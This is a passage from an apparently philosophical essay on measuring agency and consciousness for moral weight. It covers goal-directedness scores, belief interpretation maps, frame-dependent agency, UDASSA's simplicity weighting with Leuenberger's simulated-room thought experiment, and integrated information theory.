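$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal U$ is the goal, $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, and $\pi'$ ranges over the models. $D$ stands for each decision, $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ for what the system can observe when making it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ for the number of options. (MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness".)

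Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is to the left or to the right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Guessing at random gives $\ln \tfrac12 = -0.69$. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

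The measure is consistent with Oesterheld's point about goals that are too easy to satisfy. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, and enlarged the target region from one square to four. As the task got easier, perfect behaviour became weaker evidence that the system was pursuing that goal. But when they had the algorithm find the best-fitting goal instead of giving it one, the score stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest target squares, as if it wanted only those.

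MEG would make a poor moral weight. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change the score, which is desirable in a measure of goal-directedness but means the score can't indicate how much the cheese matters to the mouse. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions and options, so a long life of trivial choices can score higher than a short life with one important choice. And a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 with respect to wanting it, because the measure treats avoiding a goal like pursuing it. Adding a sign would fix this, as MacDermott and colleagues note, and a measure of welfare would need one.

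They mention two further limits. Almost identical systems can get very different scores if a small difference early on leads them into different situations. The score also depends on which variables we consider. For example, if goals can concern the system's own actions, any system that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score, because we can say it wants to do exactly what it does.

### Reading states as beliefs

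We can look for a mind in a system's internal states as well as in its behaviour. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), by Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, concerns whether we can interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs. MacDermott and colleagues summarise this line of work as saying that a system is an agent if its internal state can stand for beliefs about the hidden part of a decision problem. An *interpretation map* assigns a probability distribution to each internal state. The map is consistent if, whenever the machine receives an input and changes state, the new distribution is the one that Bayes' theorem would produce from the old one.

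A simple counter can pass this test. Suppose it starts at 0 and tracks flips of a coin that lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, adding 1 for each head and subtracting 1 for each tail. We interpret a reading of $k$ as a belief that the odds are $3^k$ to 1 that the coin favours heads. Each head should multiply these odds by 3, and adding 1 to $k$ does this. But if the coin instead lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, we can interpret $k$ as odds of $1.5^k$ to 1. This interpretation is equally consistent, so the counter's states don't determine how much confidence to attribute to it.

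Consistency still rules out many mappings, because the same mapping has to work for every sequence of inputs. Oesterheld's hedonic formula has no such requirement, and attributes to a brain every conclusion one could draw from its physical state. But Bob's beliefs about driving don't follow Bayes' theorem, so a strict consistency test would miss the beliefs that make him feel safe.

### Relative to a frame of reference

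All these tests require us to make some choices before we start. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts to its inputs in pursuit of them. They claim that each condition holds only relative to a choice, and call the choices together a *reference frame*:

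- We can draw the boundary in several plausible places. A person feeling their way with a stick might include the stick or not.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we use to describe it, as Kenton and colleagues themselves say about their method.
- Any system has *some* goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might want exactly that, and a rock might want to convince everyone that it is a rock. We need a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to dismiss these goals.
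- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. The argument shows that the existing tests depend on the choice of frame. They also claim that this choice is arbitrary, but that doesn't follow, because some frames may predict a system far better than others. They themselves mention predictive power as a possible way to select a frame.

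Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency depends on a frame of reference, it is a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This seems too quick, because a train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but is a matter of fact once we choose the frame. The objection is stronger for moral weight, since most people don't think a frame of reference can determine whether it is wrong to destroy something.

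Kagan and colleagues prefer to look at a system's internal workings because behaviour can mislead. A skilled poker player can lose through bad luck, and systems that work very differently inside can behave alike. They sort systems into three classes based on information processing. Class I systems react to inputs without memory, Class II systems have memory but transform inputs by a fixed rule, and in Class III systems the rule itself changes with the system's past activity. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to this class isn't enough.

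However, this doesn't seem to escape the argument about frames, because the classification depends on where we draw the line between a system's memory and its rule. Suppose a network's connection strengths change as it learns. If we count the strengths as part of its rule, the rule changes and the network is in Class III. If we count them as part of its memory, a single fixed rule determines both its outputs and its next strengths, and the network is in Class II. This choice is much like the one Abel and colleagues identify for adaptation.

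### Whether agency matters without feeling

None of these tests checks whether a system feels anything. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition based on Kenton's and describes it as functional rather than phenomenal, meaning that it concerns what a system does and not what it is like to be that system. Oesterheld's hedonic formula has the same limitation despite its name, because it ascribes happiness to any structure that contains good news about its goals.

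Long and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that agency is enough to make something a moral patient, even without consciousness. They have in mind stronger kinds of agency than a thermostat's. *Intentional* agents have states that represent how things are, how they should be and what to do, and these states work together to produce behaviour. *Reflective* agents can also accept or reject their own beliefs and desires. *Rational* agents can also ask whether their beliefs and desires are justified, and adopt principles.

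The case for giving intentional agents moral weight rests on the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, on which your life goes better when you get what you want, whether or not you experience getting it. Some philosophers use this theory to explain how we can harm people after their death, such as by breaking a promise to them. If satisfying a desire can benefit someone who doesn't feel the benefit, perhaps it can also benefit an agent that feels nothing at all. Reflective agents can also have preferences about how others relate to them. Rational agents can make agreements with each other, which some theories treat as the basis of rights. In Kant's ethics, rational agency is itself a reason for respect.

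Opponents can accept that unfelt events harm people and still deny the conclusion. The dead person whose desire we frustrate once had a conscious point of view, so it doesn't follow that we can harm something that never had one. Long and colleagues acknowledge that some people think desires matter only in conscious beings, and that real beliefs and desires might require consciousness. In that case, an unconscious system would merely behave as if it wanted things, and it would have no desires for us to frustrate. Long and colleagues also note that even some Kantians now base moral patienthood on sentience instead of rationality.

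The dispute is partly about whether consciousness matters because of what it adds to a desire or because it makes someone a subject. If consciousness only adds pleasure or pain to getting what you want, a desire without it should still count for something. If there is no subject without consciousness, the desire counts for nothing, however sophisticated the agent. Posthumous harm can't decide between these views, because both accept that the dead person was once a subject. A better test would be a system that had never felt anything but made long-term plans, revised its own aims and objected to interference. People's intuitions about such a system are probably unreliable, since it is hard to imagine one without imagining that it has feelings.

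Even people who agree with Long and colleagues can't use the formal tests alone to find moral patients. The intentional stance fits AlphaGo's policy network well, but the network doesn't reflect on whether winning at Go is worthwhile, and few people think we harm it by beating it. Kagan and colleagues warn that mistaking such performance for real agency leads to misplaced moral concern, and hold that two systems with the same informational description needn't have the same moral status. Oesterheld's formula is more permissive, since it includes every structure and relies on the posteriors to keep the weight of a policy network's "desire" to win in proportion.

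## Weighting minds by how briefly they can be located

Tomasik and Oesterheld both begin with a physical system and work out which computations or goals to ascribe to it. With UDASSA, we begin with a moment of experience and look for the shortest program that would output it. The shorter the program, the more weight the moment gets.

UDASSA stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai proposed the idea in 1998 on a mailing list about the hypothesis that every possible universe exists, and Hal Finney summarised it for the same list in *UD + ASSA* (2005). According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Paul Christiano reinvented it in 2011.

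An *observer-moment* is one moment of one observer's experience. In *Summary of UDASSA*, another version of his text, Finney makes it short enough that nothing perceptibly changes within it. Suppose we could scan someone's brain during such a moment and write down the experience, in some standard format, as a string of bits $x$. The universal distribution is the universal prior under another name, so the moment's weight is

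$$m(x) \approx 2^{-K(x)}$$

The absolute self-selection assumption is that you should regard your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with these weights as the odds. The formula can't determine which strings encode pain or delight, so someone has to list those strings, and UDASSA then provides their weights.

Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, compared this formula with two others that start from worlds. Suppose two worlds are equally simple, and one contains a single observer-moment while the other contains 99. One of these two formulas gives every moment the full weight of its world, so you are 99% likely to be in the world with 99 moments. The other divides each world's weight among its moments, so you are equally likely to be in either world.

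Dai rejected the first of these rules because it would give almost all the weight to worlds that do nothing but count. Such a world is very simple and contains a vast number of observer-moments somewhere among its numbers. The second rule makes a person's weight depend on what else counts as an observer. If we decide that insects have experiences, each person's share of the weight of a world full of insects falls sharply. Under the universal prior, the ratio between two people's weights stays the same however many insects we count as observers.

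### A world, a place and a decoder

The shortest program for your present experience probably computes the universe, finds you in it and decodes your brain, rather than storing the experience itself. Suppose the string $x$ is a billion bits long, so that a program that prints it takes about a billion bits. If the laws of physics and the universe's starting state take 1,000 bits, your place and time take 300, and the instructions for reading an experience off the matter there take 5,000, then the program that computes the universe needs only 6,300 bits. Finney strongly suspects that programs of this kind supply most of the weight of observers like us.

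The counting world no longer dominates once we include the bits needed to find a mind as well as those needed to create it. A counting program is very short and eventually prints every string, but saying where to find $x$ in its output takes about as many bits as $x$ itself. Finney (1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, credits this point to Dai and applies it to a vat of water. Among the water's billions of molecular collisions, we could pick out a pattern that matches the firing of Finney's own brain. But the program that locates this pattern would have to simulate his neurons itself, as with WordStar in Searle's wall, so the water contributes almost nothing to his mind.

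Finney notes that this replaces the question of whether a system is conscious with how much it contributes to a given mind. Dai had wanted to avoid the first question. In a message quoted in Mallah's *The implementation problem* (1999), he leaned towards basing consciousness on information instead of computation, because nobody had formally defined what it is to carry out a computation. Mallah objected that nobody had defined when a physical system contains the right information, either. UDASSA needs no yes-or-no definition, because every system contains the information to some degree, which is greater when a shorter program can extract it.

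Almond's detectors and Tomasik's interpretations also lose weight as they get longer. But they apply to a given system, whereas UDASSA also counts the bits needed to specify the world and the location within it. Suppose two identical laptops run the same mind, and the first takes 290 bits to locate while the second takes 300. Tomasik's formula gives them the same value, because the same interpretations fit both. Under UDASSA, the first contributes 1,024 times as much as the second.

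In return, we no longer have to draw a boundary around the system. This matters for an emulation that runs on encrypted data while the only key is in another galaxy. The program has access to the whole history of the universe, so it can look up the key instead of containing it. As *UDASSA* points out, this works even if somebody has destroyed the key, because the program can go back to a time when it existed. A million-bit key might then add only the few hundred bits needed to find it to the program's length. However, 300 extra bits still divide the person's weight by about $10^{90}$.

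All of this assumes that the shortest program has separate parts for the world and the location, which Finney suspects but doesn't prove. The shortest program might use the same bits twice, for example by treating the code for the laws of physics as coordinates. An arbitrary spot in the universe would then take unusually few bits to locate. If the parts overlap, we can't compare two people in the same world just by comparing their addresses.

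### The simulated room

Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, uses this kind of weighting to argue that a realistic digital emulation would be orders of magnitude less conscious than the brain it copies. In his thought experiment, a broke philosopher agrees to a brain scan in return for a large reward, and waits in a room with a red door and a blue door. A scientist calls to say he has used the scan to simulate the philosopher's brain, body and room on a supercomputer. The philosopher and the simulated version talk for a long time, each insisting that the other is the copy, until both concede that they don't know which of them is.

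The scientist then explains what the doors do.

| | Red door | Blue door |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Gets the reward | Stays broke |
| Copy | Dies under torture | Ends painlessly, without noticing |

The philosopher can't tell from anything in the room whether they are the original. The reward isn't worth the torture, so if the odds of being the original are 51 to 49, they should choose the blue door. If the odds are a million to one, the red door is better.

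Leuenberger uses $Q$ for the mathematical structure of the philosopher's experience, leaving out anything indescribable, such as the redness of red. The original and the copy have the same $Q$, so the question is whether the shortest program for $Q$ would go through the original or the copy. He divides the program into four parts.

| Component | What it does | Brain compared with emulation |
|---|---|---|
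| 1 | Computes the history of the universe from the Big Bang | Same length |
| 2 | Finds the mind's place and time in that history | Small difference |
| 3 | Works out the mind's computations from the physical events there | Much shorter for the brain |
| 4 | Works out $Q$ from those computations | Almost the same length |

If the program for the original is shorter by $\delta$ bits in total, the odds of being the original are $2^\delta$ to 1. A difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. Leuenberger thinks the real difference is far larger, since it mostly reflects the complexity of the simulator, and software usually contains much more than 20 bits of complexity. The philosopher therefore leaves through the red door and takes the money. Leuenberger adds that an efficient emulation on neuromorphic hardware (chips whose circuits work more like neurons) would have made the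 decision harder.

### Is a brain easier to read than a computer?

His conclusion depends mainly on component 3. For both the brain and the supercomputer, the program must first recognise moving electric charges. In the brain, he argues, this nearly describes what the neurons compute. In the supercomputer, the program must also interpret binary currents as numbers and work out which numbers represent the shapes, positions and electrical activity of virtual cells.

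This probably underestimates how hard it is to read a brain. Charges move throughout living tissue, and the program would have to tell neurons from other cells, find how the neurons connect, and account for chemical signals. A computer is more regular in some ways. Every memory cell of a given type follows the same rule for what counts as 0 or 1, and the simulator stores the membrane potentials of its virtual cells as explicit numbers.

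Leuenberger's estimate of $\delta$ also seems to measure the wrong thing. The program for the copy doesn't have to contain the simulator, because component 1 has already computed a universe in which the simulator is in the supercomputer's memory, where component 3 can find and use it. In the story, the machine turns the copy's state into a video call, so it must already have routines that extract a face and a voice from that state. A similar routine that reports on the virtual neurons could do much of the decoding, and a program that finds and runs it could be much shorter than the whole software.

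We therefore don't even know whether the brain or the emulation takes fewer bits to read. If reading the brain takes 5,000 bits and reading the emulation takes 4,980, the odds are about a million to one that the philosopher is the copy.

Component 2 might also favour the copy. Picking out one of eight billion living brains takes about 33 bits, but if there is only one emulation, the program doesn't need a number to pick it out. Leuenberger expects component 2 to matter little, because the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of minds, but 33 bits is already more than the 20 in his example. Even if the brain had a 20-bit advantage in component 3, the copy would be ahead by 13 bits, and so about 8,000 times as likely. Leuenberger can reply that the difference in component 3 is much larger than 33 bits, but he would have to show this without relying on the size of the simulator.

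He also assumes that the universe follows computable rules much simpler than a mind. He supports this with the physical limits on computation and the universe's low-entropy beginning, among other things, but it remains a conjecture. If it is true, component 1 is the same for both candidates and drops out of the comparison. Otherwise, there may be no such program to measure.

Suppose, though, that Leuenberger is right about the lengths, and a hundred philosophers go through the experiment. Each copy reasons exactly as its original does, so all two hundred leave through the red door. The originals get the money, and the copies die under torture. All two hundred had concluded from the argument that they were almost certainly the original, and half of them were wrong. Leuenberger could answer that the copies' torture hardly counts because they are hardly conscious. But then the weight must measure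 how much suffering there is, as well as how likely one is to be a particular mind.

### From odds to amounts of consciousness

Leuenberger compares a place with a thousand people to a place with ten. If you didn't know where you were, you would think yourself a hundred times as likely to be in the first, which also contains a hundred times as much consciousness. He infers that the probability of being somewhere scales with the expected quantity of consciousness there. If so, we can also use the odds between brain and computer to compare how much consciousness each contains.

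He considers whether the number is the probability that a mind is conscious at all or the quantity of consciousness in it. He prefers the second interpretation because the first allows for a person who believes they are conscious but isn't. Even so, he accepts that some people might have so little consciousness that we could treat them as unconscious in practice.

If the computer's weight were very low, uploading by a method that destroys the brain would be close to worthless for someone with a deteriorating brain. They could also make hundreds of digital copies of themselves and force them to do tedious work without worrying about the copies' suffering. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have proposed that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Leuenberger would change "same conscious experience" to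 "same quantity of conscious experience", a condition an emulation might not meet.

The comparison of the two places doesn't support a claim this strong. You are more likely to be in the first place because it contains more people, but each of them is only as conscious as anyone in the second. Probabilities can also differ for reasons unrelated to consciousness. If you remember boarding a flight to the smaller place, you are probably there, but your memory doesn't make the ten people there more conscious.

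Occam's razor is also normally a rule for choosing between theories when at most one is true. In the simulated room, both minds exist and have just had a long conversation with each other. If the hypothesis "I am the copy" takes more bits to state, that may give someone reason to doubt that they are the copy, but it doesn't make the copy's pain any weaker. The number can therefore be interpreted in a third way, as only a degree of confidence about which mind one is.

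*Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), a related theory, also relies on algorithmic information theory, but only to work out what an agent should expect to observe next, and it isn't directly about consciousness. It predicts that shutting down a computer simulation doesn't in general terminate the beings in it. On that view, the blue door might not be the end of the copy. UDASSA has no comparable rule for the future, because it weights each moment separately. Dai put off the question of which later moments belong to the same person because he thought predictions of the form "I will observe X" couldn't be tested.

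### Existence or care

Finney interprets UDASSA's weights as a measure of how much each moment *exists*. He assumes that only information objects, including universes and observers, exist and that the universal distribution is the basic measure of them. In a message quoted by Finney (1999), Dai says that if Finney has a larger measure than some bug-eyed alien, this helps explain why Finney is himself and not the alien. Dai compares this to a hand of cards, where the odds of getting your cards no longer help you play once you can see them, but still help explain why you got them.

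Suppose two people are in the same pain, but the program that locates one is ten bits longer. On this reading, a utilitarian must value a minute of relief for the more easily located person as much as 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours, for the other, even though neither could ever notice the difference. Making a happy person one bit easier to locate would also double the value of their life.

Finney found it somewhat counterintuitive that a mind should count for less because it is buried in noise, since the pattern contains no information about what surrounds it. He answered that if we accept that minds produced by short programs contribute more, we can accept the same for minds that are easy to find in the output. He also conceded that there didn't seem to be a unique way to measure contributions, and that penalties for running time or length of output would be plausible too. This is a problem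 for the existence reading, because if there is a fact about how much a person exists, only one of these measures can be right.

On the other reading, the weight represents how much we *care* about a moment. Two people in equal pain then exist equally, and the weight is part of our values. According to *UDASSA*, Dai gave up the approach for updateless decision theory, in which an agent evaluates decisions without first calculating its probability of being a particular observer. Such an agent can still use the universal prior to decide how much each observer matters to it.

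The care reading makes the arbitrary parts of the formula easier to accept. If a rule implies that an emulation matters a million times less than a brain, we can change the rule. But then we can no longer argue that simplicity forces us to accept the result, and we need a moral reason to care more about people whom short programs can locate. Most people think it would be wrong to care less about someone because of their postcode, and the length of the program that locates them doesn't seem a better reason.

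### The reference machine

In *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin* (1999), Finney recalls that he once proposed using Kolmogorov complexity to identify the computations a physical system really performs. Others raised two objections, which he came to accept. One was that the complexity is uncomputable, so no procedure could determine in general which systems are conscious. He considered this disappointing but not fatal.

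Finney thought the other objection was more serious. For any string, we can choose a universal machine that outputs it from a very short program. *Computability of consciousness* gives the example of a machine that describes the world so oddly that a couch maps very simply to Einstein's brain. Finney treated consciousness as an objective fact and saw no good basis for choosing one machine over another.

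In his 2005 summary, he instead emphasises that weights from different machines agree up to a constant factor, which is enough for some conclusions. If one program for an experience takes 6,300 bits and another takes a billion, the first will likely still be shorter on any machine that anyone would seriously propose.

Changing the machine could easily cancel a difference of 20 bits. So UDASSA gives a fairly robust reason to disregard patterns in a vat of water, but it can't settle how a person compares with a good emulation unless the difference in bits between them is much larger than the effect of changing the machine.

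Even if we agreed on a machine, we would seldom know the shortest program. Suppose a sleeper wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. *UDASSA* shows that the sleeper's credence in heads depends on how the program specifies a waking. If all three possible wakings take equally long programs, the credence is 1/3. If one bit specifies the coin, and a second bit is needed only after tails to specify which waking it is, the single waking after heads has as much weight as the other two together, and the credence is 1/2.

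UDASSA is harder to approximate than ideal Bayesian reasoning. Defenders could point out that nobody can calculate with ideal Bayesian reasoning either, and it is still a useful guide. But a rough Bayesian calculation resembles the ideal one and tends to give a similar answer. To apply UDASSA, we have to guess at a single shortest program, and an error of a few bits in its length changes the answer by a large factor.

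### Simple objects

Finney acknowledges that his principle seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3. If 3 takes a 10-bit program and your present moment takes a 1,000-bit one, then 3 has $2^{990}$, or about $10^{298}$, times the weight of your present moment. Finney doesn't think it contradictory to "be" something unconscious, since people lose consciousness every night, but he recommends comparing only objects similar to ourselves in nature and complexity.

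That restriction reintroduces the question of which objects are similar enough to have minds, which UDASSA doesn't answer. *UDASSA* suggests using the utility function instead, so the number 3 can keep its enormous weight because we don't care what happens to it.

We also can't do anything for the number 3, because its shortest program doesn't compute our world. The same may be true of the small animals Leuenberger mentions. If an animal has very few neurons, its experience may be so simple that the shortest program prints it directly, without computing a universe. Suppose this program takes 400 bits, while the one that finds the animal in our world takes 6,000. Almost all the weight of the experience then comes from the shorter program, and nothing we do to the animal affects that contribution. For practical purposes, we should count only the contribution from our own world, which is $2^{-6000}$.

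This avoids the worst result but doesn't remove the bias towards simplicity. If a person takes 6,300 bits to find and decode in our world, the animal still has $2^{300}$ times the person's weight. To offset this, we would have to value the animal's experience correspondingly less, much as we would for the two-state automaton in Tomasik's formula.

### Standing near a landmark

People in the same universe can have very different weights because of where they are. Suppose identical people live in a row of numbered rooms that starts at an easily described landmark. Writing 5 in binary takes three bits and writing 1,000 takes ten, so the person in room 5 gets about $2^7 = 128$ times the weight of the person in room 1,000. (This ignores the bits that mark where the number ends.) Round numbers are also easier to specify, so the person in room 1,000,000,000 would outweigh most people in the nine-digit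 rooms before it.

*UDASSA* calls this sort of result crazy, because both people's experiences feel equally real. It also notes that your weight would change as you moved around, although you don't feel more real in one part of a park than in another. It considers an alternative program that finds the start of a person's life and follows them from there, so distance from the landmark would matter only once per life. But if the program numbers the days, a person's first day takes one bit to specify and a day in their eightieth year takes about 15, so a newborn's day would count for thousands of times as much as an old person's.

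Defenders reply that real landmarks take many bits to describe. "The largest black hole nearby" is short in English, but a program would need to define a black hole in terms of fundamental physics. If every landmark needs a long description, being near one does little to shorten the description of a mind's location. This could reduce the differences in weight between minds, but each remaining bit of difference in description length still changes a weight by a factor of two.

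We also don't know which addresses are shortest. If we have no idea which of two strangers is easier to locate, it is reasonable to give them the same expected weight. We can therefore still treat strangers equally in ordinary decisions, but only because we are ignorant. If we discovered that one stranger had the shorter address, under UDASSA we would have to favour them, even though most people would regard the discovery as morally irrelevant.

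Dai had a reason to accept unequal weights. Bostrom (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, quotes him as saying that averages over an infinite universe may not converge, and that he could see no way around this except to assume one is more likely to be near the centre. Equal positive weights for infinitely many people can't add up to 1, so some people must get less weight than others. Weighting people by how briefly their locations can be specified provides a rule for this in very large worlds. But it doesn't follow that anyone should get less weight in a small world, where equal weights work.

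### Weight and utility

Someone could accept the universal prior as a measure of probability and still deny that it determines how much a person matters. In ordinary decisions, we multiply the value of an outcome by its probability because we don't know whether it will happen. If a medicine has a 10% chance of curing someone, we discount the benefit but still count the patient as a whole person.

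A defender can reply that UDASSA keeps the two quantities separate. If $V(x)$ is the value of an observer-moment, the total is

$$\sum_x m(x)\,V(x)$$

A minute of agony can have a very negative $V$ and a small $m$, just as a terrible accident can be unlikely. This answers the objection that the theory confuses weight with utility, but we still need a reason to multiply the two.

A selfish person who doesn't know which observer they are has such a reason. The philosopher in the simulated room wants to know how likely the torture is to happen to *them*, and $m$ is at least a candidate for that probability. The scientist, however, knows that there is one original and one copy, and what will happen to each behind the red door. He has no uncertainty that would justify discounting the copy's pain by a factor of a million. To discount it anyway, he has to believe either that the copy exists less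 than the original does, or that he may care less about the copy because it is harder to find.

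## Integrated information as a measure of consciousness

Tomasik's sum, Oesterheld's formula and UDASSA all depend on something we supply from outside the system, such as a way of weighting interpretations, an imagined chooser or a reference machine. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) claim that their theory needs no outside interpreter, because whether a system is conscious depends only on how its parts constrain one another's past and future states.

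The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed IIT in 2004, and he and his colleagues have revised its mathematics several times. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, presented version 3.0, and Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, presented the current version. It has two main quantities. System integrated information, $\varphi_s$, measures how far a set of units works as a single whole, and determines which sets are conscious. Structure integrated information, $\Phi$, measures how much consciousness such a set has. (The $\Phi$ of infra-Bayesian physicalism is unrelated.)

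### From axioms to postulates

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from axioms about experience. Albantakis and colleagues take it as certain that experience exists, and list five more properties that they think every conceivable experience has. They then turn each axiom into a postulate, a requirement on the causes and effects within a physical system.

| Axiom | What it says about an experience | What it requires of the system |
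|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself | The system has causes and effects within itself |
| Information | It is this specific experience | The system's present state picks out one cause state and one effect state |
| Integration | It is a whole | The system does this as a whole, and not as separate parts |
| Exclusion | It contains this much, no more and no less | The system consists of a definite set of units |
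| Composition | It has parts that are bound together | Subsets of units have their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

For example, someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body doesn't see the left half of the room separately from the right half, and doesn't see the wall behind their head.

The postulates don't follow logically from the axioms. Albantakis and colleagues call the step an inference to a good explanation, so one can agree that experience is unified and still doubt that its unity requires this kind of causal unity. Exclusion is also less obvious than the other axioms. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, consider it reasonable but not evident from introspection. A person can't tell by introspection, for example, whether some part of their brain is also having a smaller experience of its own.

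### Two gates that copy each other

Suppose two logic gates, A and B, swap states at every step by copying each other. A is currently on and B is off, written 10. To analyse the pair, we set it to every possible state and record the state that follows.

| State now | Next state |
|---|---|
| 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 |
| 10 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 |

This is the table of transition probabilities, all of which are 0 or 1 here. The calculation uses only this table, so swapping the names "on" and "off" wouldn't change the result, whereas the same swap turned "or" into "and" for Percy's device.

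The information that the present state $s$ has about a possible next state $\bar s$ is

$$ii_e(s,\bar s) = p_e(\bar s \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{p_e(\bar s \mid s)}{p_e(\bar s)}$$

where $p_e(\bar s)$ is the probability of $\bar s$ if all present states are equally likely. The state 10 always leads to 01, which has a probability of 1/4 by chance, so the pair has $1 \cdot \log_2 4 = 2$ units of effect information. (Albantakis and colleagues call the units "ibits".) Only 01 leads to 10, so the cause information is also 2.

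The factor in front of the logarithm penalises unreliable systems heavily. In an example from *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023), four reliable units have an effect information of 4, which drops to 1.95 if one unit goes into its usual next state only 60% of the time.

To find out whether A and B form a whole, we cut a connection by replacing its signal with random noise. If we cut the wire from B to A, then A's next state is random while B still copies A. The probability of reaching 01 falls from 1 to 1/2, so the loss is

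$$\varphi_e = p_e(\bar s \mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_e(\bar s \mid s)}{p_e^{\theta}(\bar s \mid s)} = 1\cdot\log_2\frac{1}{1/2} = 1$$

where $\theta$ is the cut. The loss of cause information is also 1. If the two losses differed, we would use the smaller one. Cutting both wires lowers the probability to 1/4, which gives a loss of 2.

IIT measures a system's unity at its weakest point, the *minimum partition*. To find it, we divide the loss from each cut by the largest loss such a cut could cause in any system. Here the results are 1/1 and 2/2, a tie. IIT 4.0 breaks ties by taking the cut with the larger loss, so $\varphi_s = 2$. The opposite rule would have given 1, and it is hard to see how we could tell by introspection which rule is right.

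Neither gate affects itself without the other, so $\varphi_s$ is 0 for A alone and for B alone. It would also be 0 for the pair if there were no wire from B to A, because a cut in that direction would then make no difference. Any *feedforward* system, in which signals never return to where they came from, likewise has a $\varphi_s$ of 0.

We can now calculate $\Phi$ by looking at each subset of the pair. Since A is on, B must have been on one step ago and will be on at the next step. Cutting A off from B would lose 1 ibit about each of these facts, so A contributes 1 to $\Phi$, and by the same reasoning so does B. The two gates together contribute nothing more, because they jointly determine only what they already determine separately. $\Phi$ also includes overlaps between causes and effects. A's cause and effect are both "B is on", which adds 1, and the same kind of overlap for B adds another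 1. The total is $\Phi = 4$.

$\Phi$ depends strongly on the wiring. Albantakis and colleagues compare several networks of six slightly noisy units. In one, the units form a ring and each copies the unit before it, which gives $\varphi_s = 1.74$ but a $\Phi$ of only 7.65. Another network has more varied connections and a $\Phi$ of 11,452. Its connections produce 27 subsets with their own causes and effects, and over 1.5 million overlaps among those causes and effects.

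### Only the maximal system counts

Many overlapping sets of units can have a positive $\varphi_s$. In an example with three units, A, B and C, Albantakis and colleagues find values of 0.17 for A and B together, 0.13 for all three and 0.04 for A alone. By the exclusion postulate, only A and B form a conscious system, and C is part of its background. We then remove A and B and repeat the search among the remaining units.

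This rule solves a problem that Oesterheld's formula leaves open. A five-by-five Game of Life board contains 33.5 million overlapping structures, but if the cells are the units, it contains at most 25 conscious systems, since no two can share a cell. However, finding these systems would take a very long search, as the full table of transition probabilities alone has $2^{50}$ entries, or about $10^{15}$.

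Exclusion also makes a system's consciousness depend on its surroundings. If stronger connections to C raised the value for all three units from 0.13 to 0.18, A and B would stop being a conscious system of their own, even if nothing between them had changed. Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that this conflicts with the axiom that experience exists for itself. Barrett and colleagues reply that the axiom only makes consciousness independent of an observer's point of view, so external matter can affect it. This removes the contradiction, but small changes outside a system can still end its consciousness. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* gives the example of people who communicate so intensely that the group becomes conscious and its members no longer are.

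*How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* explains that, under IIT's assumptions, a system that isn't maximal exists at best from the perspective of another conscious entity. The excluded sets therefore lack independent existence as well as consciousness, which is a strong conclusion to draw from the difference between 0.17 and 0.13.

### The conscious grid

The best-known objection to IIT comes from Aaronson, who uses the name "Pretty-Hard Problem" for the task of finding a criterion to determine which physical systems are conscious. In a 2019 talk, *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, he notes that nobody has an independent consciousness meter to check a proposed criterion. We can still ask whether the criterion's results are believable.

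Aaronson's counterexample, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, is a network of XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. Circuits like this check data for errors. He connects the gates in an *expander graph*, where each gate has only a few connections but any division into two large parts cuts many connections. The network therefore has no weak point, and its $\Phi$ grows without limit as we add gates. Nobody knows the $\Phi$ of a human brain, but if it is finite, a large enough network of XOR gates exceeds it. As Pautz (2018) summarises the objection, IIT implies that some very simple systems are conscious, because simple systems can have arbitrarily high integrated information.

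Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi pointed out that the calculations didn't use the latest version of the theory, but agreed that the network would be conscious. Tononi added that a flat square grid of gates would also be conscious, so the gates don't need to form an expander graph. If a grid has $n$ gates, a cut down the middle crosses about $\sqrt n$ connections, and Aaronson estimates the grid's $\Phi$ at about $\sqrt n$. A grid of a trillion gates would then have a $\Phi$ of about a million.

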